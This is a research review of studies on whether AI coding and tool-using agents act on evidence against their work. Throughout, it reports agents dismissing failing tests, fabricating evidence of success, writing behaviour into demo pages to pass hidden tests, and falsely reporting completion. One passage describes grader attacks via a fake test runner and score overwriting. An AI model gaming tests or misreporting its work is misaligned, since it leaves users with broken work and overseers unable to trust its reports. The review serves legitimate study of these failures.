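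Some systems already look for evidence that could prove them wrong. *AIGS* (2024) describes one for machine-learning research in which a separate agent handles falsification. The agent searches the record of past experiments for the largest jumps in performance, picks a factor that might explain one, and runs the experiment with that factor changed. It repeats both versions several times before deciding whether the explanation holds. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, which designs a sequence of tests that could refute a hypothesis and combines their results to limit false positives. In a comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and much faster. But POPPER works only with existing databases, and in one of its published errors it took a statistical association in one type of blood cell as evidence that a gene was involved in regulation when it wasn't.

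For this reason, Fa and Culjak also want agents to design new experiments, and to treat their conclusions as hypotheses until someone has run those experiments. This part of the proposal lacks the cost advantage, because a trial that gives people vitamin D is as slow and expensive as before.

An agent can also easily meet a requirement to attempt refutation without really testing its claim. It can run ten checks that the claim was bound to pass, as Wason's participants did with 20-22-24, and report that the claim survived. An agent can also wrongly reject a true claim, because a claim that goes through enough checks will probably fail one by chance. Both problems are smaller if the agent has to write down before each check what result it expects, what result it would expect if a rival explanation were true, and how it will treat a single failure among many passes.

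## What coding agents do when their own tests fail

Coding agents usually test their work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests on real Python projects and ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Agents therefore regularly see results that could contradict them, and they never fix some of the failures.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines these leftover failures. It tests ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks drawn from the histories of real projects. Each task follows one feature through two to ten stages. In one example, the first stage adds a function that starts a job, the second adds a function that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets jobs take files as input. The agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and builds on its own earlier code in one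 continuous session. After each stage, hidden tests check both the new and the existing behaviour, but the agent never learns the results. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of finished features.

The agent's last self-test passed in about three quarters of all stages. It failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of those (87.5%) the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. The agent had run the same test on the stage's starting code before saying so in only 23 of the 321.

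### What a baseline run settles

A baseline run is a test run on the code as it was before the agent's changes. Suppose the agent in the shop example edits the checkout code, then sees a currency-conversion test fail and thinks the test was already broken. To check, it can set its changes aside with one command in Git, the version-control program that most projects use, run the test on the old code, and restore the changes with another command. If the test fails on the old code with the same error, the agent's changes did not cause the failure, but if it passes, they almost certainly did.

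Few checks separate two explanations as well as running the failed test on the old code. Suppose this baseline run gives the wrong result 2% of the time, whichever explanation is true. An agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that the failure is old can be 98% sure of it if the test also fails on the old code. This takes only one more run of the test.

Running a failing test on the earlier code doesn't always show whether the agent caused the failure. A flaky test needs several runs on each version. A test of a new feature fails on the old code because the feature isn't there yet. In a task with several stages, the code at the start of a later stage includes the agent's earlier work, so a failure that predates the stage may still be the agent's own mistake. To rule that out, the agent has to run the test on the original project.

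An agent can also run the baseline correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Claude Fable 5 did this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, where each request starts a new conversation. The agent was working on lkml, a small Python library that writes structured text. An earlier request had specified that a named block must begin with its name, a space and an opening brace, with no colon, and the agent had implemented this. Two old tests still expected the colon. (The project's developers had rewritten those tests when they made the change, but the agent did not have their versions.) Two requests later, the agent ran the tests, saw the two failures, and confirmed with a baseline run that its latest change had not caused them. It then added the colon "so all tests pass", which broke correct code. Fable 5 passed in five of its eight attempts at the same request.

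The baseline run showed the agent when the failure began, but the agent also needed to know whether the code or the test was wrong. The same confusion appears in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which tested nine models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 large steps, each with a budget of two to four hours. One task was to extend PDAL, a library for processing 3D point data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specifies 0. It accepted this because the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

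### Whether the dismissals were unreasonable

A failing self-test was a poor indicator of whether the new code worked, so dismissing 321 failures after 23 baseline runs was not necessarily stubborn. The table gives the share of stages that passed the hidden tests of their new behaviour.

| Percent of stages passed | Last self-test passed | Last self-test failed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agents | 52.7 | 45.2 |
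| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.5 | 46.4 |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 52.6 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.9 | 48.0 |

When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the averages were 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, so harder stages don't explain the small gap.

These figures imply that a stage ended on a failing self-test about 12.5% of the time when the new code was right and 15.4% of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.125/0.154, or about 0.81. An agent that was 90% sure of its code should therefore be 88% sure after such a failure, whereas the informative test in the shop example would have lowered its confidence to 36%.

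One likely reason is that agents fix the failures they can trace to their own work, so broken old tests and missing services are probably common causes of the failures that remain at the end of a stage. An agent that had learned this from experience would be right to suspect that a remaining failure was unrelated to its work.

However, the comparison uses only the hidden tests of new behaviour. When an agent calls a failure unrelated, the failure is usually in another part of the project, and these tests would not show whether the agent's change had caused it. Such damage was uncommon, at least among runs whose finished feature worked, where only 3.3% had broken existing behaviour.

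In at least 155 of the 321 stages where an agent dismissed a test failure as harmless, or about half, the new code was wrong and the stage failed. This minimum comes from the overall results. About 166 of the 367 stages passed and 201 failed, so even if all 46 stages without a dismissal failed, the other 155 failures must have been in stages with one. Some of those dismissals may still have been correct, because a stage can fail for a reason unrelated to the dismissed test.

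So when the agents dismissed failures, they stated plausible guesses as facts. They knew only enough to say "This failure is probably old." Skipping the baseline run is hard to defend, because the run would have taken little effort and settled most of the guesses. Tencent's own model, Hunyuan 4 Preview, dismissed 44 of its 46 failures and checked five of them.

Some of the failures that agents leave unfixed directly identify the fault. The study of request chains sampled 300 requests that agents had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had named a test that also failed in the hidden grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last ran it. In another case from Zeng and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 was moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14. Its type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data,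 flagged 11 methods. The agent judged them acceptable, and the step failed.

Other agents acknowledge the problem but stop without going back to the code. In 26% of the failed steps in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features in its final message, with a median of 66 minutes still available.

### Mistakes from earlier stages

Agents in *FEATUREARC* overlooked far more errors than they dismissed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

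This looks like good support for Kraishan's view that agents mostly respond once they see a fault, and that unreported faults are the problem. But the 50 errors may have been the most visible and the easiest to fix, so agents might not repair two thirds of the rest even if someone pointed them out.

In most of these stages, the agent missed an error rather than ignoring evidence of one, because the researchers withheld the hidden test results and the agent saw nothing that contradicted its earlier work. The agents could have looked for errors, for example by writing new checks for the earlier specifications, but their own tests rarely covered earlier stages. They also did not test more when something was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a passed one.

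Failing one stage often led to failing the next, because each stage builds on the last. Agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% if they had failed it. The gap was almost as wide among agents on the same stage (72.6% against 29.0%), so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it, although weaker agents may account for some of it. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

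Self-tests were least informative after a failed stage, when the agents most needed them. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and ended on a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

### Error signals in runs that succeed and runs that fail

Agents that work in a terminal get more explicit feedback, because a failed command often prints an error. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 terminal runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses. The 89 tasks ranged from configuring a server to repairing code. In each of the 1,184 runs that failed, annotators marked both the decisive error, after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

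In one failed run, Gemini had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and control who could use it. Its first command began with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and the output was "sudo: not found", which means only that sudo was not installed. Its second command was to create the folder without sudo and, only if that succeeded, use sudo to add a group of users. The output was again "sudo: not found". This error came from the second step, so the folder must have been created.

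The agent drew the opposite conclusion, writing that it lacked permission to create the folder. After a few more attempts, it built a copy inside its home folder and set the access rules there. Its final check showed every rule in place on the wrong folder. Listing the contents of /srv at any point would have exposed the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues classify this as a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. False premises were the decisive error in 30.7% of failed runs. Continuing despite evidence against an assumption was the decisive error in only 4.1%, and misreading an output in 4.4%. The categories overlap, since the sudo case also involves a misread output. Even so, ignoring contrary evidence seldom seems to be what first makes a run go wrong.

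It may matter more afterwards. About three quarters of successful runs and of failed runs received a visible error signal. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% of the failed runs. (The 92% must refer to runs that received a signal.)

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Annotators placed the point of no return in hindsight, at the step after which no correct recovery followed. Successful runs have no such point, so a response at any step counts. Half of the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16, too late for a response to count. In many cases, a good response would also have moved a run out of the failed group. The figures show that successful agents nearly always deal with the errors they see, but not that 63% of failing agents would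 have succeeded if they had paid attention.

"Impossible" is also too strong. In another run, GPT-5 was supposed to build a website inside a git repository but ended up in the wrong folder at step 2. The annotators put the point of no return at step 6. At step 23, git returned an error because the folder was not a repository. The label records only that the agent never recovered. It could presumably still have moved its files to the right place after the error.

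The researchers also recorded what agents spent most of their remaining steps on after that point.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
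| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The second row matters most for the question of revision. These agents noticed that something was wrong and kept changing the code in response, but they didn't change their diagnosis. Each repair made sense if the diagnosis was right, and a string of failed repairs was evidence that it wasn't.

Fabrication was more common than the table's last row shows, because the table counts each run only under its main behaviour. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point used fake evidence to claim results or completion. In 84% of these runs, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it seems that agents fabricate once a run is failing and that fabrication seldom causes the failure.

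Agents look much more flexible in successful runs. In 71% of these runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, usually within about five steps, while recovery attempts in failed runs lasted a median of 12 steps. Any step that went wrong counts as an error here, and many were presumably easier to fix than a mistaken belief about the whole task. Still, counting only failed runs would miss most of the times agents successfully change course.

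### Tests that share the agent's mistake

An agent that misreads the specification can make the same mistake in both its code and its test, as with the tax rule in the shop example. If the faulty code passes the test as often as correct code would, passing is not evidence that the code is correct.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 8.6% of all submitted requests failed the hidden tests. The rate was almost the same, 8.3%, for requests submitted after a passing run of the agent's own tests.

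Checking more of the specification helps only somewhat. In *FEATUREARC*, agents passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages where their checks touched every requirement, and in 42.1% where the checks touched only some. In 239 stages, an agent started from sound code, checked every requirement, saw its tests pass, and still failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused more than half of these failures. The study's first author examined 60 such stages to see whether the hidden tests had been unfair. The agents had the information they needed in all 60. In 34, the first expectation that the code failed to meet was stated outright in a specification the agent had received. In another 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the existing code.

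An agent may break correct code to satisfy a test that expects the wrong result. In *Multi-step SWE*, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server. Its workspace included the standard for the command that moves messages between folders, which specifies the order of the command's arguments. The agent reversed that order to match a test it had written. This change made the program wrong, but it still counts as a revision in response to a failed check under the definition used here.

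Zeng and colleagues found that runs that passed a step differed from runs that failed it mainly in what the agents checked their work against. The successful agents tended to use something they had not written:

- For TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent conformance suite from packages on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing Gemini 4 Argon run tested only against OpenSSL, one existing implementation.
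- For a tool that reads debugging information, a successful agent compiled the same programs in two versions of the format and compared the results. They should have matched, so a difference would expose an error, and this comparison catches one that Claude Fable 5.1 left in place.
- In moving an old application to newer software, two agents each upgraded a component without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other, running GPT-6 Astra, left it in.

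Tests that come with the task are independent of the agent, but they can cover too little. A Claude Fable 5.1 run on a web-page layout engine passed every public test but still sized floating elements wrongly. Only two public tests covered the layout of these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

Agents can also test the right behaviour in the wrong place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 real software bugs. Twelve of the bugs needed changes to fewer than ten lines in one file, yet no agent fixed any of them. The best agents found the right file every time, and their fixes passed the agents' own tests. In ten of the twelve cases, they had repaired a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

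One of the twelve was in matplotlib, a plotting library. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution for display, and saving the figure stored the doubled value. Each time someone saved and reloaded the figure, its resolution doubled again. The correct fix is three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent instead edited four files of display code to prevent the doubling. In another of the twelve, the agent found the correct fix and then abandoned it.

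Among the 19 agents, those that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to fix more bugs (a correlation of 0.50). The correlation can't establish how much testing contributed, because the sample is small and stronger models may both test more and write better code. One agent fixed 78% of the bugs while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

### Changing the test instead of the code

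The 367 failures in *FEATUREARC* leave out any stage where the agent edited a failing test until it passed, because that stage would count as ending on a pass. Hidden tests would catch the faulty code, but they would not reveal that the agent had altered its own test.

Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own grading system to see how easily a program could cheat. One attack planted a fake test runner that marked every test as passed, and another used a background process to overwrite the score. Both worked until the team moved the scores and the test runner out of the agent's reach. The attacks show what an agent with enough access could do, but they don't measure how often agents try.

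An agent can get a similar result without changing the tests, by building only what they check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. They judged the result with 222 browser tests of the table's behavior. In six runs, the agent had no access to these tests and relied mostly on its own small tests, which did not cover clicking, dragging and similar interactions. The finished libraries passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

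In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the 222 tests as it worked and see which ones failed, but it could not see the tests' code. In 11 of these runs, it ended with at least 221 passes. The tests needed a demonstration page to display the table, and in seven runs the agent wrote some of the behaviour directly into that page, leaving the matching part of the library missing or unused. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

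In those seven runs, the agents responded to every failing test, and the test results indicated that the work was done. The study covered only two models and 18 runs, so it can't establish how common this is. But it shows why a record of failures followed by fixes is weak evidence that an agent is revising its work towards what the user asked for.

In the lkml project, the right response would have been to edit the old tests, since the developers had removed the colon from them. Fable 5 changed the code and left the tests alone, which a reviewer watching for altered tests would have approved. To tell whether the tests or the code was wrong, the agent would have had to look up why the code had no colon. The change responsible for the missing colon was in the project's history.

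## What agents report when their checks fail

If the agent in the shop example stops while its test still shows a total of $110, its final message can mislead the user in several ways. Only some of these conflict with the agent's own log.

| What the log contains | What the agent tells the user | Type of report |
|---|---|---|
| The test failed | "All tests pass" | False report |
| The agent ran no tests | "All tests pass" | False report |
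| The test failed | "I moved the discount before the tax" | Omission |
| One order with one code passed | "Every discount code now works" | Overstatement |
| The test passed, but its expected total was wrong | "The test passes and the bug is fixed" | Honest mistake |

Hidden tests can't distinguish a false report from an honest mistake, because the code is wrong in both cases. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a file of general rules to follow in each project. Codex followed a rule about protecting against repeated requests, although the tasks didn't ask for that protection. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. This was true of its own tests, but fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed.

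Tools can also confirm that they saved a value when the value is wrong. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had agents fill in grids, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up and saving values. A tool's confirmation meant only that it had stored the value. Of the 1,074 runs that agents called finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed saving.

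*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, counts a report as unsupported only if the agent's actions, files or development results contradict it. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed completion. Agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 other reports, and the records contradicted none of them.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. An agent could easily do this by making a small edit after its last test. A report by DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to excuse, because the agent reported that two benchmark tasks had scored zero in every round when its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four declines it had recorded for the version it delivered.

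Even when the log contradicts an agent's report, the agent may not have known the report was false. It may have overlooked the result or lost it when the harness shortened the conversation. The clearest evidence that an agent knew is its written reasoning. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, for example, agents questioned a false result in their reasoning and then reported it anyway.

### Matching real reports to logs

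In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents, to study reports from ordinary software work. They began with cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported.

For each claim, the researchers compared the agent's wording with the user's request and the records of the agent's work, and noted what contradicted the claim or what support it lacked. They used later checks only if those checks covered the same code under the same conditions, because the code might have changed in between. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

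| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder listing showed ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it |
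| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

Misreported check results belong to the second category and made up only 21 of the 339 claims (6.2%). In one case, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". Biome can print that line even when it finds problems, so the filter would have hidden any errors from the agent. A later check found a formatting error.

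To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues also took a random sample of 435 reports, whether or not a user had challenged them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond them, so the share of reports that hid a failed check was much lower than 37%.

A rough calculation suggests how many did. The researchers scored a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published accuracy implies that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. If 6.2% of those were misreported checks, that would be about 30 claims, in at most 7% of the 409 reports. The true figure could be higher, because the 6.2% comes from claims that users challenged, and users may notice a broken feature more readily than a misreported check.

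The detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the log up to that point. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and log and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Accusations that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |

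One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code used a "Load more" button. Only FaithDetector caught this. It also raised some false alarms, such as flagging as unsupported a claim that a standard installation command had created its usual file. The accuracy figures exclude claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the log, and those are probably the hardest for a detector too.

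### False success in customer service and app tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents report after they fail. Its larger dataset contains 9,876 runs in which eight models handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In 1,730 of them, the company's systems did not end up in the state the task required.

Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording. In 35.6% the agent claimed success, with phrases such as "has been processed", and in 43.5% it admitted failure, asked to continue or transferred the customer to a person. The rest were unclear. The share claiming success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to use its reasoning to argue that the action should have worked rather than to check whether it had.

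The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in personal apps for email, shopping and music. Some agents end by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. Advani left out two harnesses in which agents recorded success every time they finished. The runs used GPT-4o and other older models.

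Some of these reports were plainly false, such as a message about a $686 refund that wasn't in the airline's database. But an agent that books the wrong flight and truthfully reports that it made a booking would also count as a false success. In AppWorld, agents recorded a status without seeing the evaluator's tests. The percentages therefore combine false reports with honest mistakes. They are also calculated from failed runs only, and the 616 customer-service cases make up 6% of all runs in that dataset.

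False success made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest level of AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This is probably because agents fix most of the problems they notice on easy tasks, so the remaining failures come mainly from problems they missed, while on hard tasks they more often get stuck and know it.

The rate was only 3% in the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was solved. An agent may be less likely to claim success when the customer can contradict it. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the phone company's tasks differ from the other two settings in many other ways.

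Advani also tested whether other models could detect false successes from the customer-service logs. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 64%, and giving it the full requirements of the task didn't help. The models tended to treat confident language as a sign of success. A simple statistical program trained on the wording of labelled runs scored about 83% on new tasks. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the program rated most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes, though half of the reviewed runs would be false alarms. Reviewing the same share using the best model's ratings would catch 13%.

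FaithDetector's better results don't necessarily conflict with this. It uses a newer model and checks whether the log supports a particular claim, which is easier than judging whether the whole task succeeded, as Advani's models had to do.

### When agents report failed steps as complete

Zeng and colleagues classified the closing messages from their multi-step software tasks. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway. It blamed the time limit in 3% and left no final report in 19%.

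Claude Opus 5.5 classified the messages from a sample of 2,157 steps without being told which model had written each message or whether the step had passed. When some of the messages were classified again, the new labels matched the originals 94.5% of the time.

The agents in the 26% gave up early but told the user what was wrong. The 52% is harder to interpret because many of those agents probably had no failing check to report. A step counted as failed if it missed any part of the hidden grading, and agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed.

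A report of completion with no stated problems is still weak evidence of success. Agents gave one in 73% of the steps they passed, so the likelihood ratio is 0.73/0.52, or 1.4. Such a report lowers the chance that a step failed from 65% to 57%. It is more informative from some models than from others:

| Percent of steps failed | All steps | Steps reported complete with no problems |
|---|---|---|
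| All nine models | 65 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51 | 38 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86 | 82 |

The two Claude models named problems in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

### Why another comparison found few false reports

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found little false reporting. Each agent received a small repository and a one-line instruction. The repository allowed both a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check distinguished the two. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

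Parikh separately compared agents' closing messages with their command logs, counting runs in which an agent said tests had passed when it had run none, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did.

Task difficulty could explain much of the gap between these results and Zeng and colleagues' 52%. That figure is a share of failed steps, and their agents failed 65% of all steps, so about 34% of all steps ended in a mistaken report of completion. If agents failed only 5% of small tasks and reported 52% of those failures as complete, 2.6% of runs would end in a mistaken report, and an agent would have a 73% chance of making none in 12 runs. Agents with the same reporting habits would then look far more honest on Parikh's tasks.

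Twelve runs are also too few to rule out a substantial rate of misreporting. An agent that misreports 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of misreporting in none of them.

The other likely reason is that the two studies count different things. An agent that takes a shortcut and calls the job done has usually skipped work it could see was needed, but one that fails a hidden test may never have seen a sign of the fault. Parikh's measure is therefore closer to false reporting, while the 52% figure includes many honest mistakes.

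Agents may also fabricate less often on small tasks. In *Failure as a Process*, agents fabricated evidence of success mostly after a run could no longer succeed, and runs in a small repository would seldom reach that point.

### When the failure is in front of the model

A more direct test is to show a model a failure and see whether the model reports it. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives results from such a test in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the document published with a new model. The models summarised coding sessions in which tests had failed.

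| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

The result for Sonnet 4.6 shows that a visible failure doesn't guarantee an honest report. The two newer models nearly always reported the failure. Anthropic also says Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and summarising a session may be easier than reporting accurately after hours of work.

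The low rate for Fable 5 is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding that its successor, Fable 5.1, named problems in only about half of its failed steps. Both results would follow if Fable 5.1 reports most of the failures it detects but does not detect many others.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers Mythos 5.1, a version with fewer safeguards. In automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had finished a task. However, it was more willing than recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low.

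Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one case, the model was counting consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It made up a user's name, claimed that this user had written "well done Claude!", and reset the count. Anthropic lists this among erratic behaviours found in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored. That rate can't be compared with the percentages above, because most outputs don't follow a failed check.

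### What agents reveal only when asked

An agent can mislead a user without making a false claim. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much agents leave out of their reports on 37 coding tasks. They wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during the runs, including failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. Another model answered 92.7% correctly from the full record, but only 52.0% from the agents' reports.

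In one run, readers could not learn from the agent's reports that a test had failed earlier. In another, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found that a password change could cause a server error when certain users then opened the site on another device. Its progress reports left out the conditions that triggered the error.

The gap was almost as large on questions that two models had judged relevant to supervising the work. The reader answered 55.3% of these correctly from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. The gap is therefore not only due to reports leaving out details that few users would need, though many of the questions concern such details. A large gap also remained after successful repairs, at 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record.

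When the researchers added another brief mention of events that a report had covered too vaguely, the reader's score didn't improve. Adding the supporting evidence raised the score by 18.9 percentage points compared with the mention alone. A user who reads that "one test failed earlier" still doesn't know which test failed, why, or whether the agent fixed the cause.

The agents could supply most of this when asked about specific events, but a user who doesn't know about a failure can't ask about it specifically. The user could still ask which checks failed during the run and what happened to each, but Xu and colleagues didn't test how well agents answer such a general question.

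## How far studies of agent trajectories can be trusted

Published rates of ignored evidence range from about 20% of runs to nearly 90%. Some of that spread must come from differences between agents and tasks, but researchers can also get very different rates from the same runs by counting different things. For example, Ríos-García and colleagues report a rate of 68%, but counting only unresolved contradictions lowers it to between 8% and 24%, depending on the model.

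### Studies of failed runs

The highest rate comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. They took 95 failed runs from public collections, nearly all of them by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. In the remaining run, apparently no agent saw it. In one of the 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

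These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because agents that use evidence well are more likely to succeed, and the study left out every success. Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 1,000 runs:

| | All runs | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts on the evidence | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Agent ignores the evidence | 300 | 270 | 30 |

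Agents ignore the evidence in 30% of all runs, but in 270 of the 340 failures, or 79%. Someone who studied only the successes would get less than 5%. In general,

odds of ignoring, among failures = odds of ignoring, overall × (failure rate after ignoring / failure rate after acting)

Wang and colleagues report that in 88% of the failed runs that contained the evidence, no agent acted on it. If agents fail 90% of the time after ignoring evidence and 10% of the time after acting on it, as in the table, then they ignored it in 45% of all runs that contained it. If they fail 30% of the time after acting on it, that figure is 71%. Nobody has measured these failure rates for the systems in the study, so the 88% can't be converted into a rate for all runs.

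The study also selected faults within each run. The annotator recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any error that agents noticed and repaired. One of the collections came with human labels for the decisive mistake, and in 11 runs that mistake came before the recorded fault. The researchers checked these cases and found that most of the earlier mistakes were real errors that the agents later fixed. Because of this selection, the paper's finding that no response fully removed the error is close to true by definition.

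In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already in the trajectory when the agent made the error. Those agents overlooked that evidence while forming a conclusion, which is a different fault from failing to revise one.

Some runs did not end with an agent's answer. One of the systems, Magentic-One, has an orchestrator that directs other agents to browse, read files and write code. In 26 of its 58 runs in the public collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and stopped the loop. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures. Wang and colleagues counted the crashes with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Their own sample included 29 Magentic-One runs, of which about 16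 ended with such an answer and about 26 contained contrary evidence. At least about 13 runs therefore had both, and in those the crash removed any chance the agents still had to act on the evidence.

Shares of failures are also misleading for comparing models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failed runs of business tasks by their main fault. One category consists mostly of runs in which the agent didn't recover from tool errors or unsuccessful lookups. It covers 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but GPT-6 Astra could still be much better at handling these problems. If GPT-6 Astra failed 10% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40%, the category would make up about 10% of all GPT-6 Astra's runs and 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

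### Comparing successes with failures

Comparing failed runs with successful ones can still mislead if the successful runs come from easier tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that coding agents' failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the relationship reversed. Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, so length had partly been a sign of difficulty. A link between ignored evidence and failure could be misleading in the same way. Hard tasks may produce both more confusing results for agents to overlook and more failures, even if overlooking those results caused none of the failures.

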